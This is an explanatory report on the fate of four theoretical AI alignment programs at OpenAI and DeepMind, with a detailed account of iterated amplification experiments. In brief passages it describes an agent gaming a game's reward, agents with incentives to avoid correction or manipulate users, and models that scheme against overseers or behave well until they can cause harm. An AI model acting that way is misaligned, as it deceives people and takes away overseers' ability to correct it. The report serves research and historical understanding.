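# What became of theoretical alignment programs begun inside AI companies

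## The programs and the companies that housed them

Between 2016 and 2021, OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London each paid a few researchers to study AI systems far stronger than any the companies could build. The researchers wanted to know how people could keep such systems working toward human purposes once the systems did things that nobody could easily check. Iterated amplification and debate began at OpenAI, while causal incentive analysis and impact measures developed at DeepMind. Both companies have since shifted most of their effort to products. Some of the work from these four programs left with the people who started it, some stayed but changed its subject, and some gradually ended even though its lead researcher remained at the company.

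### Alignment, agents and language models

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The difficulty is easiest to see in an agent, a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a program that plays a video game. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, which is a number that scores how well it is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. The agent learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what the designers had in mind. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

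Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models, are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training enables them to give usable answers, write computer code or hold a conversation. When the four programs started, language models were weak and most of the interesting agents played games. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017, told TIME that his first project there used simulated robots and games because reinforcement learning worked best in those settings. Work on language models followed at about the time OpenAI trained GPT-1, the first of its GPT models.

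That project helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the prediction serves as the reward, so nobody has to write the goal down. The method is limited by the judgment of the overseer, the person (or person with AI help) whose judgments train or check a model. Most people can tell which of two summaries of a news story is better, but very few could tell which of two long mathematical proofs contains an error. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising a model on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

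### What made the work theoretical

In this report, a theoretical program is a line of research that researchers justify by arguments or proofs about future systems, not by improvements to current ones. The term concerns what would count as success, so a theoretical program can include experiments. Someone working on debate, for example, might prove that, under stated assumptions, an honest debater can beat a dishonest one before a judge much weaker than either. In 2018 such a proof would have improved nothing that OpenAI offered, but that did not count against it. The horizon is long because the work becomes useful only if much more capable systems are built.

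By comparison, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how interpretability researchers on Google DeepMind's current safety team helped build safeguards against misuse of Gemini. These researchers study what goes on inside models, and they used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. An engineer can test a probe on the model Google runs today, count the harmful requests it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags, and decide whether to keep it.

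People on the theoretical side think this kind of success is not enough. Resolution, a nonprofit that debate's co-inventor Geoffrey Irving and others founded in 2026, calls most of the companies' approaches "essentially reactive". In its view they work, but without a principled account of when they will stop working. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants grounds for confidence, possibly a proof that a training procedure converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behavior as training time and data grow. Its founders concede that such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that all of their bets could fail. They were also hoping to raise $100–150 million when they wrote this, so they had a financial interest in the comparison. The distinction is still real, and company researchers draw it too. Shah and Farquhar write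 that their team historically favored conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities because these took up effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks.

### Four programs

Iterated amplification was Christiano's proposal for training models on questions too hard for any overseer to answer directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues as building the training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones. The hope was that the overseer's abilities would grow along with the model's.

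Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in a paper from the same company in the same year. Two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method works only if a judge who could never find the right answer alone can recognize it once a capable opponent has attacked the wrong one.

Causal incentive analysis asks what an agent's situation gives it reason to do, before anyone builds the agent. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes the worry that agents might have incentives to avoid correction, manipulate users or interfere with their own training. Researchers draw a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities, called a causal influence diagram, and read the incentives from it. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, says that such a model can reveal what the agent wants to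 know and control, even if researchers don't fully understand its internal workings. The first papers appeared in 2019. The program was never wholly DeepMind's. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford records that its own Ryan Carey and DeepMind's Tom Everitt founded a working group in late 2020, with members from Oxford and the University of Toronto.

An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Penalizing such changes is a more modest goal than specifying everything designers care about, and it may be possible even if they cannot do that. The measure compares the actual state of the world with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. Victoria Krakovna led the work at DeepMind from 2018. By the time she discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021), she had tried two ways of measuring side effects, one of which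 was based on how much the agent's actions reduce its ability to carry out other tasks later. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, developed a competing measure outside the company and joined DeepMind's safety staff some years afterwards.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. In March 2019 the nonprofit created a capped-profit company that it controlled, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's leaders did this because donations would not cover the cost of computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling outside developers access to its language model GPT-3, which they could query through an interface and pay for by use.

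The founding papers on amplification and debate both date from 2018, when OpenAI had neither investors to repay nor a language model on sale, though it had both within two years. Around the end of 2020, a group of staff left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. In 2021, Christiano left to set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work. OpenAI's largest later commitment to long-term alignment, the Superalignment team, lasted from 2023 to 2024.

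OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. According to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, the recapitalization came with commitments made during a year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and holds a large equity stake in it. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, has since returned as a member of the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He helps supervise the company but does no research for it. The announcement credits him with foundational work on RLHF, which became part of the product, but does not mention iterated amplification.

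### DeepMind

DeepMind was a for-profit company from the start. The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup* recounts that Hassabis co-founded it in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million. He continued to run it from London. Its safety programs therefore began inside a company that already had a rich owner and was under little pressure to sell anything itself. That arrangement weakened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* treats the merger as the last reorganization of comparable size before 2026. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini and has tightened its rules on what researchers may publish.

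The reassignment of researchers became public in the summer of 2026, though the best-known case did not involve alignment. The Financial Times reported on July 29 that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that earned Hassabis and a colleague a share of a Nobel Prize. According to PYMNTS's account of that report, *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, most of the original authors had changed jobs within the past year, some to Gemini and others to areas such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. But a DeepMind spokesperson said in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* that many of the moves were more than a year old. The biologist John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, told the magazine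 he was not surprised, since the team had solved the problem it set itself. The case is good evidence that Google now moves even celebrated researchers toward Gemini, but since no alignment program has solved its own problem, it is weak evidence about why unfinished theoretical work might lose its staff.

On August 5 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Reuters' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* describes the change as a further erosion of the laboratory's autonomy and reports that several teams, all nontechnical, were moving into corporate Google. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers also saw a loss of independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that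 DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. Neither article reports a transfer of alignment researchers. Nolan does report that Turner resigned in June, but Turner gave Google's contract with the Pentagon as the trigger, not the direction of his research.

The safety team had changed course before the reorganization. In their July summary, Shah and Farquhar say that the team will now "focus more on landing things in production". They justify this on alignment grounds, arguing that current models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress on current models should carry over, and that choices made now may shape how later models turn out. If near-future versions of Gemini end up driving AI research, those are the versions that need to be aligned. Google was also under commercial pressure in the same years. Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the job of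 embedding Gemini across Google's products in 2025, and Reuters reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster in April 2026. Shah and Farquhar do not say that this pressure produced their reasons, and nothing in the reporting on the reorganization connects the two.

### Where the programs stood in 2025 and 2026

Both researchers who led the OpenAI programs left the company, and both who led the DeepMind programs were still at DeepMind in late 2025. Christiano's profile for MATS, a research-mentoring program, lists him as executive director of ARC and adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Irving has moved most often. *An Alignment Journal*, the announcement of a planned research journal, lists him as a former leader of OpenAI's Reflection Team and DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, and as chief scientist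 of the UK AI Security Institute. He was still posting new work on debate in mid-2025. By 2026 he was cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, according to 80,000 Hours.

At DeepMind, Everitt (2025) still described himself as leader of the causal incentives group. But a program can end even when the company keeps the researcher. In her MATS profile (*Victoria Krakovna*), Krakovna lists avoiding side effects as past research and says she now studies deceptive alignment and AI control (roughly, whether models scheme against their overseers and how to contain them if they do).

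Impact measures, however, probably have a descendant in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which applies what it calls conservative-agency methods, first developed for small reinforcement-learning problems, to the oversight of present-day AI agents. "Conservative agency" is a phrase from the title of a paper on impact measures by Turner and colleagues.

| Program and first papers | Lead researchers | Original host | Status, with date of evidence |
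|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, 2018 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Apparently no longer a distinct program at OpenAI; Resolution names amplification among its areas of interest (2026) |
| Debate, 2018 | Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | Active at Google DeepMind, where most of the recent experiments are unpublished (Shah and Farquhar, July 2026), and an area of interest at Resolution (2026) |
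| Causal incentive analysis, 2019 | Tom Everitt, with Ryan Carey at Oxford | DeepMind | Active at Google DeepMind with a wider subject, what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals (Shah and Farquhar, July 2026) |
| Impact measures, 2018 | Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Past research for Krakovna (December 2025) and absent from the team's summary (July 2026); probable descendant in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) |

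## Four explanations of why the programs moved, changed or ended

People who worked on or watched the four programs give four main explanations of what happened. The companies-first view is that AI companies were the right place to begin, so much of the later change was progress. The product-pressure view is that commercial incentives drew teams away from distant problems. The scientific-limits view is that the methods ran into problems that would have arisen anywhere. The division-of-labor view is that theorists left because theory and engineering are better done in different places. These explanations can be combined, and Christiano accepts parts of at least three.

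### Begin where the models are

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends the work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 and gives the fullest case for building basic methods first. The reason for doing so inside a company comes from Christiano (2020), in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, a recruitment post for his team. Put together, the argument runs:

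1. The simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge its actions by their expected consequences, and to train it toward the actions they rate highly.
2. Simple versions such as RLHF will run into difficulties, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to correct.
3. Many proposed repairs, including iterated amplification and debate, also train models on expensive human judgments. Researchers need the simple version working before they can build or test the repairs.
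4. The repairs help only if the people who deploy powerful models adopt them, which is more likely when alignment already matters to their business.

The argument rests mostly on the claim that the simple version has to come first. Christiano writes that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on human judgments was impractical for mundane reasons, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Anyone proposing to fix a deeper flaw in RLHF was asking them to care about an unobserved failure in a method that nobody had built. Building the method also tests the warnings that it will eventually fail. Christiano thinks the safety community takes weak arguments for such failures too seriously, and that researchers learn more by building a system and studying how it breaks.

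When critics dismiss an alignment plan as too complicated to work, he replies that engineers get complicated things working by taking small steps and watching what happens. He also argues that alignment researchers who avoided every problem with a commercial use might do no engineering, and would then be poorly prepared to implement any better idea they had.

Unlike the points above, the argument in Christiano's 2020 post depends on the company selling a product. When he wrote it, OpenAI already had paying users for GPT-3. A model that predicts the next word of internet text is a worse product than one that tries to help the user, so misalignment was costing OpenAI money. Christiano counted this as an advantage because the people deploying the models had a reason to want his team to succeed. The seven-person team spent about 20% of its effort applying basic methods to the product, 60% on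 tasks too hard for people to evaluate, such as summarizing texts longer than the trainers had time to read, and 20% on conceptual questions and experiments with debates between humans. Successful ideas were supposed to move from concept to prototype to deployment.

In a comment under the post, Christiano acknowledged that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, still thought the team was probably doomed. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky believed the plan only moved the most important difficulties into its vaguest part. The 2023 essay addresses the related objection that RLHF hides problems by training away whatever looks bad. Christiano answers that researchers can still produce realistic failures to study by training models without RLHF, or by deliberately using a weak overseer and having a stronger one check the results. He concedes that if the whole approach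 is unworkable, most of the benefits he claims for it aren't real, but he doesn't think anyone has shown it to be unworkable. He considers it an open empirical question how likely models are to become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. The companies-first view therefore assumes that serious failures will appear, in some form, in models weak enough to study safely.

If the bet was sound and the companies did their part, ideas should have moved up Christiano's list, and researchers should have stayed on the harder work lower down after the basic method reached customers. Christiano says that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. A team that ended up working almost entirely on making the current product more helpful would fail this test, even if the product improved.

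### Product pressure

The product-pressure view starts from the same fact, that some alignment work is good for business, and treats it as the source of the trouble. Nobody quoted here sets it out as systematically as Christiano sets out his. Assembled from its holders' complaints, it goes:

1. A company that sells models has limited staff and computing power, and its products need both.
2. Some alignment research improves those products, while some would pay off only with systems that don't exist yet.
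3. Managers favor the research that helps now, and researchers who want resources and influence drift toward it as well.
4. Over several years the distant questions lose people and computing power, even if nobody decides to abandon them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, has argued that alignment research can be commercially valuable. In an exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF had removed a bottleneck in commercializing language models, and he objected that it had sped up AI development. He did not say that it drew resources away from OpenAI's theoretical work, so using his argument to explain what happened to the four programs is an inference.

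Jan Leike's explanation concerns resources. He took over Christiano's team in 2021, later co-led Superalignment, and resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities". Lawfare quotes his complaint that his team had recently been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power. Lawfare infers that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, but Leike's quoted claim is weaker. He said that safety had fallen behind products, meaning that OpenAI gave safety lower priority than products.

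Leike ran the team, so he knew what it had asked for and what it got, but he was also a party to the dispute. His statement is good evidence that safety research at OpenAI was short of computing power in 2024. It is much weaker evidence about theory in particular, because he was complaining about the treatment of safety in general, several years after the four programs began.

A company can harm a long-term program by refusing it resources, as Leike describes. It can also absorb the program by redirecting the research team's people, methods or goals into training the company's products. Absorption is harder to detect because the team may be growing and well funded while it happens. For example, a team might build RLHF as a step toward amplification and then spend the following years improving RLHF.

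If product pressure was the main cause, the programs should have shrunk after their hosts came under commercial pressure, from about 2020 at OpenAI and late 2022 at DeepMind. The programs least useful to products should have ended first. Researchers would be likely to report refused requests or reassignments, and those who pursued the same questions elsewhere should have made more progress. A program that lasted for years inside a company under heavy commercial pressure, while contributing little to its products, would count against this explanation, and causal incentive analysis at DeepMind may be one.

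### Methods that reached their limits

On the scientific-limits view, historians of these programs should look at the research before they look at the employer:

1. Each program assumed something about what models or overseers could do, or about what researchers could define.
2. Further work showed that the assumption was false, or that it held only for much stronger models.
3. Researchers at a university or a nonprofit would have met the same obstacle.
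4. Sensible researchers leave a method that has stopped producing results.

The best evidence again comes from Christiano, who told critics in the comments on his 2023 essay that most follow-up work to RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only afterwards. He had expected debate and decomposition (the idea behind iterated amplification) to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. The admission is credible because it hurts his own case. He accepted that people could have waited and worked in the meantime on approaches better suited to small models.

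Work on a method that was only early should resume once large enough models exist, but work on a method built on a mistake should not. A program can also become unnecessary. Christiano argues that a lot of older alignment work dealt with parts of the problem that RLHF solves, and that much of it would matter only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback. He doesn't name impact measures in that passage, but elsewhere in the essay he contrasts training on human evaluations with attempts to specify low impact formally. By that reasoning, there is less need for a mathematical penalty on side effects if people can mark an agent down for breaking a vase on its way across a room.

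The claim that the host made no difference is weakest for iterated amplification and debate, where the obstacle was the size of the models. A flaw in a definition is the same at Oxford and at OpenAI, but in 2020 very few organizations could give a researcher a model as large as GPT-3, let alone a much larger one. How soon a researcher could get past the obstacle therefore depended largely on their employer, so evidence that a scientific limit held back these two programs is also evidence that the host mattered.

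If scientific limits were the deciding factor, researchers should have published counterexamples or disappointing results before the work wound down, and groups outside the companies should have hit the same problems. We would also expect some researchers to keep their jobs but change their subject, as Krakovna did. Product pressure would lead to such changes too, so only the reasons for them can distinguish the two explanations.

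### Different homes for theory and engineering

The division-of-labor view treats departures as sensible, and possibly good for both sides:

1. Experiments on large models need computing power, shared code and many paid human judges, which companies have.
2. Theoretical work mostly needs time, freedom in choosing problems and a few good colleagues.
3. Researchers differ in which kind of work they do best.
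4. Once an engineering team can run without its theorists, they can do more good by leaving to work on theory.

The experiments described in Christiano's 2020 post required workers and software that a researcher trying to prove a theorem about debate doesn't need. Around 70 people supplied input to training. The team's software sampled passages from books, collected several workers' answers to questions about them, ran a language model on those answers and sent the results to someone else for evaluation.

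Christiano applied the argument to himself, telling TIME that his comparative advantage was in theory. A person's comparative advantage is the work they do best relative to the alternatives, so someone good at both theory and experiments may still be more useful doing one of them. He had spent four years on experiments largely because empirical alignment research was undeveloped and he could help start it. Once it was running, he left to return to theory. This fits the companies-first view well, since a company can be the right place to start a field even if some of its researchers should later leave.

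This explanation is easy to give. A researcher might want to return to theory whether the employer had supported it generously or ignored it, and saying so offends nobody. The explanation therefore needs support from what happened after the split. If the two sides divided the labor, company researchers should be using what outside theorists produce, and the theorists should be learning from the companies' experiments. The explanation is wrong if the companies ignored the theory, or if theorists spent years on questions that one good experiment would have settled.

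Two cases fit this explanation badly. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, another company, and the causal incentives group has lasted at DeepMind for years. Theoretical work can evidently last inside a company, at least at DeepMind when the group has university partners.

### What economists expect of corporate research

Richard Nelson argued in a 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, that private firms will fund too little basic research because they bear its cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a project costs $1 million and is worth $5 million to society. A firm that can capture only a tenth of that value, or $500,000, will turn the project down, even though it would bring society a net gain of $4 million.

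More generally, let B(x) be the benefit to society when a firm spends x on research, and let s be the share of each additional dollar of benefit that the firm captures. The firm keeps spending until another dollar brings it only a dollar back, which happens when s × B′(x) = 1, where B′(x) is the extra benefit from the last dollar spent. The best level of spending for society is where B′(x) = 1. If s is less than 1 and each extra dollar adds less benefit than the one before, the firm stops before reaching that level.

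Nelson later judged, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, that many of his points had held up, including that basic research makes possible an unpredictable but often large range of later inventions. He corrected himself on one point, noting that some results of basic research have been patented, so a firm's share is sometimes larger than he had supposed.

A firm can expect little return from a published proof about debate, because every rival can read it and most of the people who would benefit from safer AI will never be the firm's customers. RLHF, by contrast, improved OpenAI's own product. Nelson's argument therefore partly supports the product-pressure view. It predicts how much a profit-seeking firm will spend on research, but not whether managers will redirect a team they already employ. It also fits OpenAI poorly before 2019, when the laboratory had no investors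 to repay, and it doesn't explain why DeepMind, which was for-profit from the start, funded theory.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal offer one. Firms do research partly in order to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories, as Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, put it. A firm that does no research of its own can't make much use of other people's. Knowledge that leaks between firms can therefore raise research spending, where the older argument would have it fall. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, name the underlying ability: a firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and it depends largely on what the firm already knows. (Despite the similar word, this has nothing to do with the absorption of a research team into product work.)

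By this reasoning, a company might keep a few theorists to judge which outside results are worth using. That would explain a small, lasting group with academic partners better than it would explain a large program. The same reasoning also supports the division-of-labor view, because outside theorists need someone inside the company who understands their work.

The two arguments are compatible. The economists Aghion and Jaravel point out that absorptive capacity can raise spending without closing the gap between what competing firms choose to spend and what would be best for society. Companies would then fund some theory, but too little. Neither argument accounts for executives who fund alignment research because they fear a catastrophe, as several founders of these companies said they did. To the extent they meant it, spending should have held up better than either argument implies.

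### Where the explanations part

The companies-first and product-pressure views differ on how to interpret success. Christiano recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that when his team's RLHF results looked ready for production, some members began applying them, and the effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Others began experiments in which people needed AI help with parts of a task. An observer in 2020 could have seen this as the plan working or as the first stage of absorption into product work. The answer depends on whether the harder experiments kept their share of people and computing power over the following years.

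The product-pressure view differs from the scientific-limits view in implying that a different host would have changed the outcome. The cleanest test would have been to run the same method at two institutions at once, but nobody did. Debate comes closest because Irving worked at several institutions, but the available models improved each time he moved, so any gain is hard to attribute to the new employer.

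At OpenAI, dates can't separate the effects of commercial pressure and scientific disappointment, because the two arrived together. GPT-3 brought in paying customers, but it was also the model on which the follow-up methods disappointed Christiano, who left about half a year after it went on sale. The dates are more informative at DeepMind, where the heaviest commercial pressure came only after ChatGPT, so Gemini can't explain the decline of a program that had already faded by then.

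The weak point of the division-of-labor view is its assumption that theorists can manage without the largest models. Christiano's hundredfold error suggests that this is false for part of the work. A mathematician can prove a theorem about debate anywhere, but testing whether real models satisfy the theorem's assumptions may require much larger models than a nonprofit can afford to train.

Leike and Christiano, who led the same OpenAI team one after the other, seem to disagree about the company, but they may both be right because they left at different times. Christiano left in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and two years after leaving he still defended his decision to start there. Leike had joined OpenAI believing it was the best place for his research, according to 10News' *Former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat to shiny products'*. He stayed until 2024 and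 left over the company's priorities.

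## Iterated amplification: was the obstacle the company or the size of its models?

Until Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021, the main obstacle to iterated amplification was probably the models. OpenAI supported the work with staff, paid judges and its largest language model, but the results still fell well short of what Christiano had hoped for. OpenAI apparently never took the method up again as a separate program after its models improved. That is harder to explain, and the company may have mattered more by then.

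### How the method works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that some tasks lack a practical training signal. A computer can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably judge the design of a city's transit system by looking at it, and waiting ten years to see how the system performs is too slow.

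Their solution is to give the overseer help from the model in training. Call the overseer H and the model X. When H faces a question that is too hard, H puts easier subquestions to copies of X and works out an answer from the replies. X then learns to give the team's answer by itself. That makes X a better assistant, so the team can answer harder questions, and X learns from those answers in turn. In the 2018 version, four processes run at the same time:

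1. H takes a question, asks X a subquestion, reads the reply and asks another. After a fixed number of these, H writes a final answer. The software records every decision H made.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place on a much larger set of questions, again with copies of X answering the parts.
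4. X learns to predict the team's final answer from the original question alone.

H′ is meant to save the overseer's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions. H has to keep providing examples after the first batch because X's replies keep changing, and H′ has to learn how H would respond to the new ones.

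DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar loop. Its search procedure found better moves than its neural network could alone, and the network learned from them. But the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how the overseer chooses to combine the parts. For the transit system, that includes deciding which risks are acceptable and how to weigh cost against service. Christiano and colleagues hoped X would pick up these value judgments as it learned to be competent.

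### Two rounds of a small example

One of the 2018 tasks is like following directions through a row of lockers, each containing a slip of paper with a locker number on it. In a row of five, locker 1 might point to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The task is to find which locker you reach after following four slips from locker 1, and the overseer can open one locker at a time.

In the first round X answers at random, but H can follow two steps without help. H opens locker 1, finds a 3, opens locker 3 and finds a 5. After training on many such answers, for many different arrangements of lockers, X can answer two-step questions immediately.

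In the second round, H takes on the four-step question and asks X where two steps from locker 1 lead. X answers 5. H then asks where two steps from locker 5 lead, and X answers 4. H now knows that the four-step answer is 4 without having opened any lockers. X then trains on four-step answers until it can give those immediately too, and the next round can reach eight steps.

If σ(x) is the number inside locker x, and σᵏ(x) is the result of following k slips, the overseer's rule is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra step for odd numbers. Each round doubles the number of steps X can handle, so n rounds cover 2ⁿ steps even though the overseer never does more than a few. (The real processes run continuously, so the rounds are a simplification.) If everything goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of overseers would have answered. The splitting only generates training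 data, so X may find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole instead of working the way the team did.

### What the toy tasks showed

Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind. X had to follow slips through 64 lockers, work out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, add up a function's values over inputs matching a pattern, find the root of a tree, and measure the distance between two points in a network. A short hand-written program replaced the overseer and split each question correctly.

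They compared amplification with ordinary supervised training, in which X sees the right answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed no correct answers to the full questions and called the hand-written program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task.

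That was a real result, because the loop could easily have failed. X was learning from a target that kept moving and contained X's own mistakes, yet training stayed stable. But every task came with a perfect method of splitting it. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world questions, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. They also used only tasks whose answers a computer could check, while the method is meant for tasks where nobody can check them. And they had X imitate the team's answers, although they expected important applications to have X maximize a reward learned from the team.

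The experiments didn't depend much on OpenAI. X was a small network, and a university group could probably have run them too. The open questions were about language, where OpenAI's models mattered much more.

### Summarizing books

Christiano had planned to have a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018. He later judged that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. The closest thing to such a prototype that OpenAI published was *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., September 2021), which came out after he had left. It describes versions of GPT-3 trained to summarize whole novels. Christiano and Leike managed the project, part of the work on hard-to-evaluate tasks that took most of the team's effort in 2020.

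Summaries of novels are hard to supervise because a paid judge took over 12 hours to read a novel and more than an hour to summarize it. So the software cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The software then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, and repeated this, usually through three levels, until a single summary of the book remained. At every level, people wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two by the model, and the team trained the model on those samples and choices. A person judging a summary near the top level read the model's summaries from the level below instead of the book, so each judgment took less than a fiftieth of the time.

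To test the model, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best version of the model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Over 5% of its summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Training on the upper levels of the tree was disappointing. A model trained only on the first branch did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

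*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* fairly calls its method "a specific instantiation" of iterated amplification, but the method left out the parts that made the 2018 proposal ambitious. A fixed algorithm divided the text, so neither a person nor a model had to work out which subquestions to ask. And no model learned to produce the book summary in one step, whereas the 2018 proposal trains a model to give, on its own, the answer a person would reach with help from copies of the model. Without that step, the model can't take on harder questions each round. The experiment did show that a model's work on the parts can help people supervise the whole with a manageable amount of effort.

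Wu and colleagues left out the final step mainly because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, and a model that read a whole novel would have needed far more. The same limit weakened the human judgments. Wu and colleagues would have liked judges to treat the lower summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something looked wrong. They decided against this because of the short window, the extra software and the harder job for the judges. They also did little tuning of the largest models because of the cost of computation. A company willing to spend more could have paid for that tuning, but there was no version of GPT-3 with a longer context to use.

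### Do hard questions break into easy ones?

Amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy. The main objection is that some questions can't be answered in pieces, because the answer depends on seeing everything at once. Wu and colleagues give an example from their own results. A character in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. They also describe a harder case, in which small signs of love or resentment are scattered through a novel. Each is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so a major theme never reaches the final summary. Splitting the text more intelligently might prevent the first error, but it may not prevent the second.

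Christiano and colleagues had replied to this kind of objection in advance. They argue that splitting a question doesn't have to be efficient, because X can learn from the team as long as the team does even slightly better than X alone. The copies can work one after another, so they may manage tasks that people couldn't split up and do in parallel, and they have no office politics. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite these handicaps, so teams of copies should be able to as well.

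The reply is stronger on efficiency than on errors. If X answers two-step locker questions correctly 99% of the time, the team gets about 98% of four-step questions right, because each needs two correct replies. If X copies the team perfectly and nobody corrects the mistakes, accuracy at 64 steps is 0.99³², or about 72%. An overseer who checks the replies can do better. In the network task, the hand-written program tested whether a suggested next point was really connected to the starting point. The judges in the book project had little to check against because they were told to consider only the text the model had been given. Full books scored lower than any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating up the tree.

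The nonprofit Ought (2020) ran into related trouble in an experiment without AI models. People argued for claims about film reviews, using short quotations and intermediate claims, and other people each judged one step of an argument without seeing the rest. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, wrote that the goal was to learn whether amplification, debate and similar methods were viable. Across 49 arguments, the combined verdicts were right 55% of the time when judges saw only the main claim, 65% with one level of evidence and 69% with two. Ought picked the rules for combining judgments afterwards, separately for each depth, and with other rules the two-level figure fell as low as 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Some evidence wouldn't fit into a quotation of 200 characters. One reviewer called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", and only details spread across the review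 showed that they weren't in high school.

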